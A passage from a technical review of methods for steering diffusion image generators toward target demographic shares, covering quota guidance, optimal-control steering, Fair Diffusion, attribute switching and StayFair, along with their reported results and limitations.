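d'Audiffret and colleagues replace the averaged probability with fixed quotas. For a batch of ten and an even target, the quota is five men and five women. At every step, the program finds the assignment of images to groups that fits the current scores best, then pushes each image towards its own group. In the running example, it would usually assign "man" to the one existing man and the four most masculine women, and an assignment can change if the scores do. The user describes each group in a sentence, such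 as "a person with eyeglasses", and an image-text model similar to CLIP turns the sentences into directions for the push. This removes the need for labelled images. They report fairness scores that were the best or close to the best for every attribute they tested on CelebA-HQ.

### Generation as a control problem

Guidance corrects the batch one step at a time and has to guess how the images will turn out. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, instead plan the corrections for all steps together, using the finished images. They treat denoising as a physical system that moves by itself from noise to image, and add a small steering force $u(t)$ to its motion. The best force minimises

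$$D(\hat p\,\|\,q)+\frac{\rho}{2}\int\|u(t)\|^2\,dt$$

where $\hat p$ contains the group shares of the finished batch, as averages of a classifier's probabilities, and $q$ contains the target shares. The integral adds up the force over the whole process, and $\rho$ sets its price. With no force, a typical batch from the running example would cost about 0.37 nats. A force is worth applying only if it lowers the divergence by more than it costs, which keeps the images close to those the model would have generated anyway.

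Shen and colleagues used a batch objective of a similar kind to change a model's weights, whereas here the result is a force for one particular batch. The program finds it by repetition:

1. Generate the whole batch with the current force, which is zero in the first round.
2. Classify the finished images and compute the divergence from the target.
3. Work backwards through the denoising steps to find how a small change at each step would affect the divergence. Call this sensitivity $\nu(t)$.
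4. Update the force with $u\leftarrow\xi u-\frac{1-\xi}{\rho}\,\nu$, where $\xi$ is slightly below 1.
5. After about ten rounds, generate the batch one last time.

If the sensitivity stayed constant, the force would approach $-\nu/\rho$. Ten rounds would take it 40% of the way there with $\xi=0.95$, the value used for the face diffusion model, but only about 10% with $\xi=0.99$. Both $\rho$ and the number of rounds therefore limit the force.

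Luan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on faces from models trained on FFHQ. They compared it with particle guidance, which steers toward the same target at each step but classifies a rough estimate of the finished image. The table gives the total variation from equal shares, and then FID, for the diffusion model of faces.

| Equal shares of | No steering | Particle guidance | Optimal control |
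|---|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 0.21; 50.7 | 0.15; 114.8 | 0.023; 48.6 |
| Two genders | 0.042; 50.7 | 0.043; 78.0 | 0.005; 48.4 |
| Four racial groups | 0.56; 50.7 | 0.37; 104.4 | 0.028; 45.6 |
| All 24 combinations | 0.57; 46.3 | 0.44; 127.0 | 0.11; 41.3 |

The control method also handled skewed targets. When the target was 20% women and 80% men, total variation fell from 0.26 to 0.009. On CIFAR-100, the method did less well with more classes. When the target was equal shares of five classes, total variation fell from 0.083 to 0.028, but with 100 classes it fell only from 0.186 to 0.141. FID improved from 15.5 to 13.1 with five classes and to 12.6 with 100.

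The comparison may be unfair to particle guidance. The researchers chose each method's settings for the face experiments by lowest total variation, so particle guidance could have run at a strength that matched the shares slightly better but ruined the images. They also tuned their own method separately for each target, with values of $\rho$ from 0.0002 to 0.002 for the diffusion model of faces. A user with a new target might need to do the same. The face results come from only about 1,000 images per method, which is a small sample for FID.

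The method is slow. On CIFAR-100's tiny images, with 18 denoising steps and ten rounds, it took 912 milliseconds per image in batches of 8, 260 in batches of 32 and 203 in batches of 256. Memory use rose with batch size, from 1.2 to 29.5 gigabytes. A backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as a forward one, so ten rounds plus the final generation take roughly 31 to 41 times as much as ordinary generation. In the running example, generating five images for each one kept and discarding the surplus women would take far less computation and would not alter any image. By this estimate, optimal control takes less computation than discarding only when men make up less than about 1.2% to 1.6% of the base model's output.

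### Earlier methods: prompts and switching

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) use words to steer each image that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates. A lookup table identifies prompts with a known bias, such as "a photo of a firefighter". The program then adds a second guidance term that steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with equal probability. Changing the probabilities sets a different target, such as 70/30.

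This approach needs no batch, so it works for someone who wants a single image. But it changes more images than necessary, and it does not favour the faces that are easiest to change. In the running example, random assignment would turn an average of 4.5 of the nine women into men and would turn the one man into a woman half the time, so it would make five changes on average instead of four.

Friedrich and colleagues tested 150 occupations, grouped by whether they had mostly women or mostly men. After the correction, the median share of women in both groups was between 46% and 54%, although individual occupations still varied. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the word also means an appliance, and instructions that went beyond two genders gave unreliable results.

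*Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces attribute switching, which instead aims to make two groups' images so similar that a classifier can't tell them apart. The program starts generating an image with one group in the prompt or label and switches to the other partway through. For example, an image might get its coarse structure from "man" and its details from "woman".

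In a test with Black and white faces, a classifier trained on ordinary generated images made errors on 8.5% of real photographs, averaged over the two groups. With switched images, the error rate rose to 54.8%, about the same as guessing. Switching preserved other information. A classifier trained on switched CelebA images still recognised smiles with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 88.4% before switching, while its accuracy on gender fell from 93.0% to 55.7%.

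That is useful for someone who wants to remove gender from training data, but it doesn't make half of the images show men. The images Choi and colleagues present include a woman with a moustache and a man in a pink dress. Such images may widen the range of people a model depicts, but counting men and women wouldn't measure that.

### How the guidance scale shifts group shares

A correction made at one guidance scale may fail at another. Kim and colleagues, who separated guidance bias from model bias in *Stay Fair!*, explain why. Guidance multiplies the probability of each image $x$ by $f(x)^w$, where $f$ measures how well the image fits the prompt and $w$ is the strength. The ratio of men to women then changes by the factor

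$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^w\mid\text{man}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^w\mid\text{woman}\big]}$$

Suppose a model generates equal numbers of men and women without guidance, but $f$ is 0.4 for every image of a man and 0.6 for every image of a woman. The share of men would fall to 40% at $w=1$ and 12% at $w=5$, so a modest difference in how well the two groups fit the prompt would make a balanced model heavily biased.

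Equal averages would not prevent this. If $f$ were 0.5 for every man, but 0.2 for half of the women and 0.8 for the other half, both groups would average 0.5. At $w=5$, the women with high values would dominate and the share of men would fall to about 16%. Kim and colleagues therefore derive a stricter condition, that $f$ must have the same distribution in every group. The ratio above then equals 1 at every strength. This preserves the model's original shares, so a model that generated 10% men would still generate 10%.

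The theorem applies to the distribution that guidance is supposed to produce at each noise level, which real samplers don't follow exactly. Kim and colleagues extend the result to the sampler's actual output only for Gaussian data and a particularly simple form of $f$, so for photographs the condition can guide design but isn't a guarantee.

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. In a toy experiment with coloured digits, guiding one diffusion model with two classifiers that had opposite colour biases moved the colour shares in opposite directions. In text-to-image models, the effect also depends on the null prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, this prompt seems to lean towards women, so subtracting its score pushes the images towards men. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance raised the majority's share in 96% of tests with male-dominated occupations, but in only 40% of tests with female-dominated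 ones.

StayFair, their correction, works differently for the two kinds of guidance. If a separate classifier provides the guidance, they train it with a penalty on differences between the distributions of its outputs for men and women. For classifier-free guidance, they shift the null prompt's embedding along the line from "female" to "male":

$$E(\varnothing_y)=E(\varnothing)+\alpha(y)\,\frac{E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})}{\|E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})\|}$$

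Here $E$ is the text encoder, $y$ the prompt and $\alpha(y)$ the size of the shift. Because guidance subtracts the null score, moving the null prompt towards "male" moves the images towards women. A search finds the $\alpha$ that makes the shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales as similar as possible.

The main measure of success is the range, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across guidance scales. On CelebA with classifier guidance, StayFair reduced the range from 20.6 to 3.5 percentage points for "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair". FID improved even against reference images matched to the target shares. For 33 occupations on FLUX.2, the range fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and scores for image quality and fit to the prompt barely changed. Some of the remaining range is probably noise. With 100 images at each of five scales, chance alone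 would produce a range of about 8 points for an occupation with a 14/86 split if the images at each scale were independent.

The images were still far from balanced. At its worst scale, FLUX.2 deviated from an even split by an average of 36 points with StayFair and 44 without it. Reaching an even split also requires correcting the model. When Kim and colleagues applied StayFair to Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, the range fell from 19.3 to 9.4 points and the average bias stayed at about 14. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen guidance scales reduced the range only to 12.0 and raised the average bias to 16.5.

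Fair Diffusion also depends on the guidance scale. At high scales, the guidance from the prompt outweighs the guidance toward the assigned gender. Adding StayFair reduced the average bias from 5.4 to 3.8 points.

Searching for $\alpha$ requires generating many images for each prompt. A faster version generates ten, five at each of two scales, and looks up a value that worked for similar prompts. On prompts outside its lookup table, it reduced worst-case bias in Stable Diffusion 3 about two thirds as much as the search did. But five images per scale is a very small sample, and the lookup sometimes chose a shift in the wrong direction, which can make the bias worse.

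### Fooled classifiers and collapsed poses

Steering with a classifier's gradient, like fine-tuning with one, can exploit the classifier's mistakes. If one of the four new men in the batch still looks like a woman to most people, the measured share of men is 50% but the share most people would perceive is 40%. The usual correction for classifier error doesn't solve this, because steering can favour images on which the classifier is less accurate than usual.

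The published evaluations do little to detect classifier errors. Luan and colleagues measure attributes with the same classifier that steers the images. One version of their method, based on flow matching, scored a total variation of exactly zero for gender, with 480 images classified as men and 480 as women. Independent draws from a perfectly balanced model would miss an even split by more than one percentage point on average, so this result shows how tightly the method controls the classifier's labels, but not how people would see the faces. Parihar and colleagues evaluate their images with the classifier that labelled their predictor's training data. Human raters, or at least a classifier with different training data, would test these methods better.

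Unlike fixed quotas, distribution guidance and the control method also allow ambiguous faces to satisfy the target, because both use averaged probabilities. In a batch of one, for example, only a face that scores 0.5 gives an even split.

Early in denoising, classifiers are unreliable for a different reason. Many guidance methods estimate the finished image in one step and classify the estimate. At high noise levels, that estimate is a blurred average of all the faces that could still emerge, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) also relies on such estimates, but adjusts the prompt's embedding instead of the image. d'Audiffret and colleagues avoid the blur by training a small network to predict the image-text model's representation of the finished image directly from the U-Net's activations.

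Steering can also make the images less varied. When d'Audiffret and colleagues guided a CelebA-HQ model towards an even split of men and women, the faces became sharper, but all of them faced the camera from the centre of the frame. The images had collapsed towards a typical man and a typical woman. Also guiding the model towards rarer images brought back some turned heads and older faces. A bias score wouldn't detect the collapse, and FID might even improve if the sharper faces outweighed it.

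Small batches limit how precisely a method can match a target. If the target is 13% men, as among American nurses, the nearest quota in a batch of ten is one man. The model will then generate 10% men unless the program varies the quota between batches. Otherwise, batch size seems to matter little when there are only two groups. Distribution guidance had a bias score of 0.062 with batches of 10 and 0.046 with batches of 100, with no steady trend between them. More groups need larger batches. On CIFAR-100, the control method worked best with about five images per class in each batch for even targets and up to ten for skewed ones.

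Finally, a batch method should not balance every prompt. If someone asks for ten pictures of "a male nurse", a program that enforces an even split would turn five of them into women. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that leaves prompts alone if they already specify the attribute. For neutral prompts, it removes the existing gender signal from the layers that connect the text to the image and inserts a chosen one. It works on one image at a time, and across four models it reduced the average gap from equal shares by up to 87%. But a gate that looks only for explicit group words would not have prevented Gemini's mistakes. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, so the program would classify it as neutral and diversify the images.
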